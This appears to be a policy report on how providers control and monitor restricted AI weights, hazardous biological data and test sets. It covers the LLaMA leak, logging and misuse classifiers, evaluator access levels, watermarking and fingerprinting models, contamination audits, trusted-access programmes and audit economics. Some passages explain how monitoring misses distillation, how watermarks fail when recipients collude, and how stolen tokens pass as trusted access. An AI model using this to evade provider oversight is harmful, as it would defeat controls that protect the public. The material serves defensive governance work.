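Google wrote its AlphaGenome terms to bind anyone who uses the weights, but a company normally has no contract with a stranger who finds a leaked copy and has never seen its terms. The stranger also hasn't accessed the provider's computers, so the remaining claims are copyright and trade secrets. Copyright is doubtful for weights and stronger for test questions. A trade secret claim works only while the material remains reasonably secret, and only if the stranger knew or should have known where it came from. The provider's best claim is against whoever leaked the file, if it can identify them.

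### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA large language model in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. The weights leaked on 3 March, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts, and anyone could then get them without applying.

Meta responded with takedown notices, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub later that month. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that receives such a notice normally removes the material to avoid liability. The person who posted it can object, and the site then restores it after about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Meta could therefore get copies removed without proving that it owned any copyright, but if the person who posted a copy objected, Meta would have to sue to keep it offline.

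Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and recipients contested its notices. A lawsuit would have required a judge to consider whether copyright protects model weights, and a loss would have weakened Meta's position on every later model. The notices probably slowed the spread a little, but they are not evidence that a court would have agreed with Meta.

In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use under a licence with a prohibited-use list. People who download Llama from Meta now have to accept its terms first, which removes some of the doubt about whether they agreed to them, but users often repost models with the terms changed or missing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they were writing about outsiders stealing closed models. Meta had already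 given LLaMA to many approved recipients, any of whom could have passed it on.

### Military researchers and Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about military matters. They described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable-use policy. The paper is good evidence that the researchers used Llama, but not that the army put the tool into service.

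Meta would have found these researchers unusually hard to sue. If they had taken the weights from the 2023 leak or from a repost, they had probably never agreed to Meta's terms. If they had agreed, Meta would still have had to show a financial loss from the use of a free model, then persuade a Chinese court to act against a military institute. A trade-secret claim would have failed because the weights were already widely available online. Better drafting would not have helped, because the ban was already clear. The case is a much weaker guide to enforcement against a British or American university that signs an agreement and wants to keep its access.

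Days after the report, Meta announced that it would allow US government agencies and contractors to use Llama for national security work, and it later extended this to allied governments, so the ban on military use now depends on who the user is. The ban also matters less to anyone looking for an unrestricted model. McDuff and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek attached behavioural restrictions to its earlier models, including DeepSeek V3, but released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not ban military use.

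## How can a provider monitor what recipients do?

A provider has to infer a recipient's purpose, because no monitoring method reveals it directly. A log can show that an account sent a particular request, and a hidden mark can show whose copy of a model leaked. The provider has much more evidence while the material is on its own computers than after a recipient has taken a copy.

In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff and colleagues call the tools for detecting breaches of responsible-use licences "severely lacking". Open-source projects rely on automated code scanning, manual review and reports from the community. A scanner can find a licensed model inside a program, but it is much less useful for finding out what the program's owner does with the model, because the same code could rank recipes or job applicants. McDuff and colleagues expect any solution to be partly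 social, and suggest a public forum where people could report violations. They also think that developers who can't track use may deliberately weaken their models in forbidden areas instead. Their position paper does not test any tracking tools.

### Logs and classifiers on hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can record the account, time and text of every request, along with the answer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends adding cryptographic signatures so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. Such a log is very good evidence of what an account did, but weaker evidence of who was using it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used them to copy large volumes of customer data.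 Requests made with a stolen token look at first like those of the trusted application.

Some checks don't require anyone to read the requests. Software can flag a login from an unexpected country, an odd combination of datasets, or heavy downloading in the week before a researcher leaves their institution. The main weakness of these checks is false alarms, because providers have few good records of normal behaviour. A scientist who runs one very large experiment a year will look suspicious on that day. Limits on how much each user can retrieve make bulk copying slower. Providers can also plant decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could never fold. Opening a decoy is a strong warning sign, although a legitimate researcher could open one by accident.

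An automated classifier reads each request or answer and estimates whether it is harmful. When misuse is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Someone has to review the flags, or the provider will block a lot of legitimate work.

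Classifiers also miss harm that shows only across many requests. A person who wants to distil a model can send thousands of ordinary questions, and only the overall pattern looks unusual. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing patterns of queries as well as session logs. Classifiers also cannot reliably distinguish a safety tester from an attacker, because both may send the same prompt. The provider may even have to turn the classifier off for approved testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can better estimate a model's full capabilities by testing a version that does not refuse requests and has no such filters.

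### Deeper access for outside evaluators

AI companies increasingly ask outside organisations to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Charnock and colleagues divide the access these evaluators receive into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues also use.

| Access level | What the evaluator receives | What the tests gain | How the developer could lose the model or its secrets |
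|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers to prompts and minimal information | Basic detection of dangerous capabilities | Systematic querying to train a copy |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of output words, and substantial information | More precise measurements and better-targeted tests | Reverse-engineering of the model's size and design |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate risk assessment | Direct theft of the weights, or tampering with them |

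The main benefit of deeper access is that evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the safety organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator finds nothing after a week with only a chat interface, it may be unclear whether the model is safe or the test was poor.

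Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when evaluators can only send queries and high when they can read the model's internals. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. They based the ratings on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. They call the ratings indicative, so the order of the risks is more informative than the labels.

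Under structured access, an evaluator can analyse the weights without possessing them. The evaluator sends an approved analysis to the developer's system and receives only the result. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can also prevent the people who run a computation from copying the data inside it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations. Some also require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Simpler controls include environments that block exports and accounts that expire automatically, which limits how long a thief could use a forgotten login.

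These controls make AL3 access much more reasonable for a major release than emailing the weights to an evaluator. Some risk remains, because an evaluator learns where a model's safeguards are weak and could reveal those weaknesses without taking a file.

### Four steps in a trusted research environment

A trusted research environment can check its users at four points, and each check produces a different kind of evidence.

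A provider can require a physical security key as well as a password at login. The combination is harder to share casually than a password alone, though a researcher can still lend a colleague both. The platform can also record what the researcher promised to do and supply only the variables that the approved project needs. A team approved to study asthma can't easily study diabetes if its workspace contains no diabetes records. Limiting the data is as close as monitoring comes to enforcing a purpose by technical means, but it fails when the permitted and forbidden projects need the same data.

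A provider can also monitor the analysis itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends isolated virtual machines that accept no incoming internet connections and let users install only approved software. Some environments also keep a public log of every job run on real data, so a reviewer can see exactly what the researcher calculated and compare the code with the approved project. But code that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity may look the same whether its author wants to design a vaccine or a weapon.

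The last step is the output check, which UK Biobank's platform lacked. Reviewers normally look for information about individual patients. For hazardous biology, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that they also look for dangerous genetic sequences and usable laboratory protocols. It would prohibit researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. It gives no error rates for output checks, so a provider can't tell how much the checks reduce the risk.

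Health researchers have used such environments at scale, for example OpenSAFELY in England. Training large AI models inside one is harder because the environment needs secure access to a very large computing cluster.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* also proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which match the amount of monitoring to what an AI model could learn from the data. Each level from BDL-2 upwards keeps the technical controls of the level below and adds more.

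| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access condition | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None; monitoring is optional | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Audit logs, anomaly detection, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's stated intent |
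| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Accredited identity | Security keys, anomaly detection across institutions, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How readily human viruses spread, how severe they are, and how they evade immunity or treatment | Approved use | A trusted research environment, confidential computing, decoys, monitoring of typing and cursor movements |
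| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening | Facial recognition, full provenance records, shared misuse detection across institutions |

At BDL-1, the provider records what the user says they intend to do. It approves the use only at BDL-3 and above, where the data also stay inside a controlled environment. This seems right, because approving a purpose achieves much more when someone can check the work that follows.

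The case for restricting data rests partly on experiments with two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Both performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral training data. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the claim that such data matter, but also shows that someone who already has the data can undo a developer's decision to exclude them.

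The proposal applies only to newly created data, since existing sequences are already widely available. It would need revision if models could learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences alone, and some already predict viral fitness that way. The assignments of data to levels are still hypotheses.

### Canary strings

A canary string is the simplest tool for detecting contamination once a recipient has a copy of a test set. Developers who want to avoid contamination can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model later reproduces the string, its training data almost certainly included it.

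*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, sets out a procedure for detecting leaks by searching a model's output for a 28-character string. The procedure first looks for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then counts how many characters differ between the string and each stretch of output, to catch copies with a typing error or a missing letter. The string appears both in the public code and in every question of the private set. If a model reproduces it even though its developers never had access to the public code, that suggests the private questions leaked. But a developer can rarely prove that a web crawl missed a public page, so a separate string for the private set would make the evidence much clearer.

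If a model does not reproduce a test's canary string, that proves very little, because the model may have trained on the string without reproducing it, or on copies of the test that lacked it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method relies on developers noticing and respecting the string, so it does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Many providers don't use canary strings at all. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), four widely used tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) contain none.

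### A different mark in every copy

A provider can trace a leaked model if each recipient's copy carries a different hidden mark. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes how to do this for models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The provider trains a set of small add-ons once. Each add-on stays inactive until the model receives a secret phrase, then steers the text towards particular experts. The provider merges a different combination of add-ons into each recipient's weights without further training.

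The combination works like a serial number. An eight-digit number that uses only the digits 0 to 5 needs 48 add-ons, six for each position, and allows about 1.7 million (6⁸) combinations. To read the number from a leaked copy, the provider enters the secret phrases and observes which experts the model uses. If someone offers the model as a service, the provider has to use the probabilities of the output words instead, which some services don't reveal.

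In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right recipient up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from outputs. The first figure is the best result and the second is the worst, so they can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues assume that the leaker lacks the resources to train an equivalent model or distil this one on a large scale, and that the provider has kept the unmarked original secret. The method can't protect a model whose ordinary weights are already public.

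Recipients can attack simple marks by combining their copies, for example by averaging the weights. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together and each has a copy. Simple marks identified a single leaker about as well as the paper's more elaborate method, but failed when data owners colluded.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses collusion by giving each mark to a random selection of recipients. When a leaked model responds to a mark, the provider gives a point to every recipient whose copy had that mark. Innocent recipients share some of the marks by chance, but the colluders should score highest if there are enough marks. Liu and colleagues use codes based on a similar idea that work up to a chosen number of colluders, so twenty recipients working together are much harder to identify than two.

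A mark can show which recipient's copy leaked, but not who leaked it. Liu and colleagues mention a leak that Mistral attributed to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". A mark would have led Mistral to the customer, which would still have had to find the employee. The mark also could not have ruled out that an intruder stole the customer's copy. And a provider can check for a mark only once a copy surfaces, so marking would not reveal a laboratory that quietly used its own copy for a forbidden project.

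Providers of data can mark copies too. Several three-letter DNA codes stand for the same building block of a protein, so a provider can use different codes in each recipient's copy without changing the protein. The provider of a test set could similarly vary the wording of its questions. Editing may remove such marks, and a recipient who rewrites every question will probably erase them.

### Recognising an altered model

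A company could fine-tune restricted weights and sell the result under a new name. The provider can use model fingerprinting to test whether one model derives from another, and does not always need to have prepared the original in advance.

Some fingerprints are features that a model already has. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several of these on models altered by fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the model), compression or merging with other models. One measure based on the weights showed almost no similarity after pruning, even though the models were related. Another stayed below 0.58, where a score near 1 indicates a match. A method called TrFP scored close to 1 on every fine-tuned model. A provider that relies on a single measure could easily miss that a company had copied its model.

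Other fingerprints are secret questions that the provider has trained the model to answer in a particular way. *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives for its fingerprints across the models it tested. Fewer of these fingerprints survived when another model made up a larger share of a merged model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) finds earlier question-and-answer fingerprints easy to notice and fragile in most real deployments. It ties the signal to a whole subject or language, such as all questions in French, so that small changes to the questions don't hide it.

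A provider that can only query a suspicious service has less evidence. In a case study, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with itself through OpenAI's service and measured a similarity of 0.943, while three unrelated models scored about 0.50. The matching model was unchanged, so the case study does not show that the method would recognise a fine-tuned or merged version.

A fingerprint match does not prove a breach, because many licences allow derivatives. A match is most useful when the provider can see from outside what the model is being used for. If a company charges for an app and the model inside matches weights licensed only for non-commercial use, the provider has a strong case.

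*CANARY* (2026), which is unrelated to canary strings, tests whether a derivative was trained on harmful data by comparing its internal activity with that of harmlessly fine-tuned models. In the main experiment, it separated harmful from clean fine-tuning perfectly, even when only 1% of the training data was harmful. The threshold keeps false positives below 2.5%. But a safety researcher may train a model on harmful data to learn how to repair such models, and the test would flag that model just as it would flag a criminal's.

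### Testing what a model was trained on

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. But it also assigns a high probability to text that is easy to predict, so a tester needs to know what probability the model would have assigned to the same text without training on it.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how much training on a document changes a model. The researchers reran a 50-billion-token stage (a token is a word or part of a word) in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with public training data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with a version the original developer had already released, which was trained on the same data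 in the same order, except for the inserted documents.

The standard comparison caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If an auditor used it to check 1,000 documents, 100 of which had been in the training data, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. The best variation Banaei and colleagues tried used a separate threshold for each type of document and caught 31.4%. No real auditor would have such a perfect comparison model. Without any comparison model, the methods performed only slightly better than chance.

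Testing a whole collection works much better than testing a single paper. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Auditors who trained their own comparison model by the same recipe would need 14 pairs, and those who used an earlier published version would need 87. The test also caught most individual papers once the model had trained on them between four and eight times. These results come from one small model, and few companies publish enough about their training for an outsider to build a close comparison model.

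Results are worse under realistic conditions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three leading methods to 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 tests (60%). One method compares the suspected questions with questions the model has certainly not seen. It did well when the two sets were alike, but a difference in style between them could produce a false positive. Another generates its own comparison text and needed far more material than a typical benchmark contains. In one group of 32 tests, the third method reported training every time, although training had occurred in only half of them.

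A finding of no contamination may also mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share of a test that an audit can detect with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here α is the share of questions the model trained on, and e is how far training on a question shifts its audit score, in standard deviations. The effective number of questions, m, is 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) when the auditor compares n₁ suspected questions with n₀ clean ones.

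For a test like FrontierMath in early 2025, with 250 known problems and 50 held back, m is about 42. If training shifts the score by half a standard deviation, the audit can reliably detect contamination only when about 77% of the known problems were used in training. If half were used, it would miss the contamination about half the time. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that sample sizes calculated from the formula failed in all nine settings where they tested them properly. They recommend simulating the actual audit beforehand and reporting its power along with its result.

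A hold-out set also makes these audits much easier, because it gives auditors clean comparison questions, which they usually lack. *Excess Separability* proposes that providers choose the set at random when they create a test, then release it separately or on request to people who agree not to redistribute it. None of these methods detects a developer who used a test only to choose between versions of a model, because the questions never entered the training data.

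### Licence notices that disappear

Terms can also disappear as people pass on models and datasets. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. The audit covered 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models on Hugging Face, and 28,516 applications on GitHub.

Jewitt and colleagues then selected the 28,724 chains in which every item had one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow almost any use but require people who redistribute the material to keep the licence text and copyright notice. The researchers used software to search the files for both.

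| Item | Number checked | Includes the full licence text | Includes the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Developers rarely passed on complete notices. Only 16 of 58 models kept the notice of a properly documented dataset, and applications kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 links from a properly documented model. The search may have missed some text in unusual places, but it found 93.6% of relevant files in a validation test, so missed text can't explain most of the missing notices.

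The audit measured missing paperwork under licences that prohibit very few uses. It did not look for forbidden uses, and it provides no direct evidence about recipients who have signed an access agreement. Its findings suggest that Google can't safely assume that every copy of AlphaGenome will come with its terms, even though Google requires recipients to pass them on. A later recipient may break a restriction without ever having seen it.

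The audit also shows why automated tracking works better for documents than for conduct. Software can check thousands of projects for a missing paragraph, but no comparable file records why someone used a model. Even the origins of models are often unclear, since training datasets were named for only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models that Jewitt and colleagues started with.

### Researchers' confidentiality

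Detailed monitoring can expose unpublished ideas to the provider, which may be a competitor or the subject of the research. When an outside evaluator tests a company's hosted model, for example, the company's logs record the test questions and how the evaluator works. Some controls for BDL-3 and BDL-4 would also collect sensitive information about the researchers. One such control, identifying people by how they type and move a cursor, requires months of observation.

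Providers can intrude less on researchers' privacy by starting with information about requests instead of their content. Login times, locations and download volumes can often reveal a stolen account. A provider could keep the text of requests sealed, open it only after a specific alarm, and delete it after a fixed period. This approach would miss a careful user who asks for something dangerous while staying within normal limits. Stronger technical privacy measures that hide a researcher's work from the provider also hide misuse.

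For dangerous weights and the most hazardous biological data, that gap is hard to accept, and a provider has good reason to review what users do. The provider of a secret mathematics test should know who opened the questions, which models they tested and how many times, but it doesn't need the researchers' notes. When a company gives access to people investigating its model, an independent body should hold the detailed logs, particularly since some AI companies have suspended the accounts of researchers doing public-interest work.

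## Which approvals, audits and sanctions make recipients comply?

Before handing over the material, a provider has to settle who is responsible if a breach occurs and what happens next. Detecting a breach does little good without that agreement, and the provider has much less to bargain with once the recipient has the material. The table follows a grant of access from application to breach. Its requirements are suggestions, based mostly on terms that AI companies and health-data custodians already use.

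| Stage | What the term should require | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Proof of who the applicant is and where they work; notice if either changes | The applicant |
| Institutional signature | Signature by someone who can bind the institution; a named person responsible for compliance | The institution |
| Project approval | A description of the project, its users and its outputs, which becomes part of the agreement | The applicant writes it; the provider pays for the review |
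| Change of purpose | Approval before a materially different use begins; a deadline for the provider's answer | The researcher who waits, unless the provider hires enough reviewers |
| Renewal | Yearly confirmation of the users and purpose; access ends if nobody replies | The institution |
| Audit | Access to logs, copies and staff; an outside auditor if the work is confidential | The provider, unless the audit finds a serious breach |
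| Deletion | Deletion of all copies, backups and listed derivatives, with records that someone can check | The recipient |
| Breach | Notice within 24 hours of suspected misuse; suspension, then a prompt chance to respond | The recipient, including colleagues who did nothing wrong |

### Identity checks and signatures

Some of the most detailed current terms come from AI companies' trusted-access schemes, which give vetted customers access to hosted models with fewer safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals need a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI states in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its guide to a similar scheme, that buying a contract does not guarantee access to its specialised cybersecurity model.

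An identity check is worth having, partly because a provider can't effectively ban someone who can come back under another name. However, it doesn't reveal what a recipient intends to do.

The signature has to bind the institution as well as the applicant. OpenAI asks anyone who submits its cybersecurity form to certify that they have authority to sign and have obtained all internal approvals. For a download of dangerous weights, a provider should go further and get the signature from the university's contracts office.

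OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also asks about the institution's controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme and watches for insider threats. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences, the *Request access* form adds that only people with a defined and approved need should have access. A laboratory of five has to assign this work to one of its scientists, whereas a large drug company probably already employs people to do it.

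### What counts as an approved project

OpenAI limits its biology customers to activities "described in Customer's approved application", then gives examples that range from vaccine development to "life-sciences diligence". The examples cover most of legitimate biology, so in practice the approved application determines what a customer may do, as it does at UK Biobank. If OpenAI approves an application that says only "drug discovery", the clause would permit nearly all of a drug company's work.

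OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme permits "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". "Legitimate" is vague, but an auditor can check whether a test was "authorized", because the owner of the computer system either agreed to it or didn't. Anthropic likewise asks in-house teams that carry out simulated attacks to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Biology has no close equivalent, because there is no system owner who can give consent. The nearest thing is approval by an institution's biosafety committee, but the reliability of that approval depends on how careful the committee is.

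Anthropic divides its cybersecurity scheme into three tiers and asks for more evidence at the higher ones.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
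| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application, which makes a slow decision less disruptive. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic has announced a separate verification programme for the life sciences.

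### Approving users instead of purposes

In June 2026 the US government became involved in choosing who could use two new AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers on 26 June. The same day, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after the Commerce Department effectively banned the model (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)).

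It is unclear how much the government decided in OpenAI's case. AsiaOne reported that only customers the administration approved could use Sol. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials saw the list. In July the government cleared Sol for a broad launch. Later that month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was taking over the selection of early users, while a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

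Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers and the government would select "trusted partners" for early access. The administration finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies had read it, but the preview had largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme that month as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, although outsiders were confused about it.

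A list of approved users is easy to enforce, because software can check whether an account is on it. It is also quick to draw up, which matters when officials think a model could help attackers within days. But a list alone doesn't limit what those users do. A bank that gets early access to fix its own software could also use the model to build a trading product, unless another term forbids it. A list can also deny access to a small company with an excellent defensive project, simply because the company isn't on it.

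A company that the government leaves off an unpublished list also can't tell what it would have to change to get on it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, warns that an administration could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism without knowing the criteria or the names on the list.

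Approving the user and the purpose together works better than approving either alone. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), written exceptions to the company's rules may "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". Similarly, contractors may use OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme for governments to support an approved government mission, but not for their own corporate security. OpenAI can check the account at login and, if something looks wrong, compare the logs with the approved purpose.

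### Changes and renewals

Recipients who must ask about every small change to a project will probably stop asking. OpenAI requires customers in both schemes to report material changes to their application, and treats failure to report them as a material breach. Reporting is a lighter requirement than approval, but in the biology scheme a laboratory that moves from vaccines to toxins presumably needs new approval as well, because its work no longer matches the application. OpenAI gives no deadline for deciding whether to grant that approval.

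Anthropic lets an approved organisation add users without reapplying, although at the two higher tiers the new users must belong to the team named in the application. A provider of weights or test questions could treat changes of purpose similarly. A recipient might only need to report a repeat of an approved experiment, but would need approval for a new hazard, a new kind of output or a new commercial beneficiary. The provider could promise to answer requests for approval within, say, 15 working days.

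Anthropic's guide gives no expiry date for an approval, but the company does make credentials expire. Until 15 December 2026, customers at the lowest tier must replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days. After that date they can't use API keys at all. These rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they don't reveal that the approved team has broken up or started a different project. A yearly renewal would reveal such changes, and the provider of a hosted model could cut off anyone who didn't reply. An expiry date may achieve little once the recipient has downloaded the weights or data, as UK Biobank's expired agreements showed.

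### Access through intermediaries

An approved customer can give other people access without sharing a password, for example by building a website that forwards their requests to the model and returns the answers. The provider sees one approved account, while hundreds of people it has never checked may be using the model.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any service that lets third parties access its models directly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives the examples of model routers and AI gateways, which typically let customers reach several companies' models through one connection. An app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to run its own features. Approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently.

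Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to review and approve their apps. The next month, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register apps at all and relied on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back prior approval for one group of services, probably because OpenAI learns least from monitoring about the people behind them.

The rule is hard to apply to apps that add almost nothing to the model, such as a "writing assistant" that forwards every request unchanged. A tutoring app that marks essays clearly has features of its own, and a website that sells a text box connected to five companies' models is clearly an intermediary.

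When a customer wants to serve clients under Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, Anthropic asks whether the clients can direct the model or see its raw output. The customer can apply for approval if its own staff run the model and review the finished report before the client receives it. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications from customers whose clients can send the model their own requests. It can remove a customer that serves clients without approval.

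The same problem arises with downloaded weights when a university computing centre hosts one copy for everyone. The provider could approve the centre as an intermediary, as long as the centre checks each user and keeps a log. The centre would take on much of the work, but research groups wouldn't have to make their own arrangements. Approving the centre this way should also let it suspend one person. A provider that can only cut off the whole centre may hesitate, because doing so would punish hundreds of innocent users.

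### How many audits are enough?

An audit right is easy to write into an agreement but takes considerable effort to use. OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum doesn't contain one, although OpenAI can demand additional documents and, as the host, has its own records of use. A provider that distributes copies needs an audit right much more than a host does.

Suppose a provider has 1,500 recipients, about the number of institutions that UK Biobank once allowed to download data, and 5% of them (75) are in breach. If the provider audits 60 recipients at random, the chance that all 60 are compliant is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The provider therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, and finds three on average.

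Auditing 60 of 1,500 recipients at random is a good way to learn whether there is a problem, but it is a poor deterrent because each offender has only a 4% chance of being audited. If breaking the terms brings a gain of G and the penalty is P, the expected penalty is 0.04 × P, which exceeds the gain only if P is more than 25 times G. Deterring an offender who stands to gain $20,000 would take a penalty of more than $500,000.

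The calculation assumes that the recipient knows the odds and cares only about the average financial result. It also assumes that every audit of an offender finds the breach, that the provider always collects the penalty, that the offender keeps the gain, and that nobody else reports the breach. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

- If an audit recognises only half of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 50 times the gain, and the chance of finding at least one breach falls to about 78%.
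- If a whistleblower separately exposes 6% of breaches, the overall chance of detection is almost 10%, and a penalty of just over ten times the gain is enough.
- If the evidence of a breach lasts through three yearly rounds of 60 random audits, the chance of at least one audit is 11.5%, and the multiple falls to about nine.

Many recipients will also comply because they promised to or fear for their reputation. The multiple of 25 applies only to recipients who would cheat if they expected to gain from it.

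A provider can find more breaches by choosing which recipients to audit based on risk. In this invented example, recipients who hold their own copies and have overdue reports are much more likely to have breached the terms.

| Group | Recipients | Offenders | Audits | Each one's chance of an audit | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 300 | 60 | 50 | 16.7% | 6 |
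| Low risk | 1,200 | 15 | 10 | 0.8% | 120 |
| All recipients, chosen at random | 1,500 | 75 | 60 | 4% | 25 |

The provider now finds about ten breaches on average instead of three, with the same number of audits. But audits barely deter recipients in the low-risk group, which may include a careful offender who files every report on time. The provider should therefore keep the exact criteria private and continue some random audits. The method also depends on the provider judging risk well. If both groups contained the same share of offenders, the provider would still find three breaches on average.

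If each audit cost $10,000, 60 audits would cost $600,000, or $400 per recipient. A flat $400 fee would be trivial for a company but annoying for a small laboratory. Charging only recipients found in serious breach is fairer to honest ones, but it gives the provider a financial reason to call a breach serious. Using an outside auditor with a fixed fee would reduce that problem.

### What a deletion certificate proves

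OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers who have installed licensed software to permanently delete every copy when the agreement ends, but don't require proof. A provider can ask for a deletion certificate, a signed statement that the recipient has destroyed its copies. Facebook relied on such statements in the Cambridge Analytica case.

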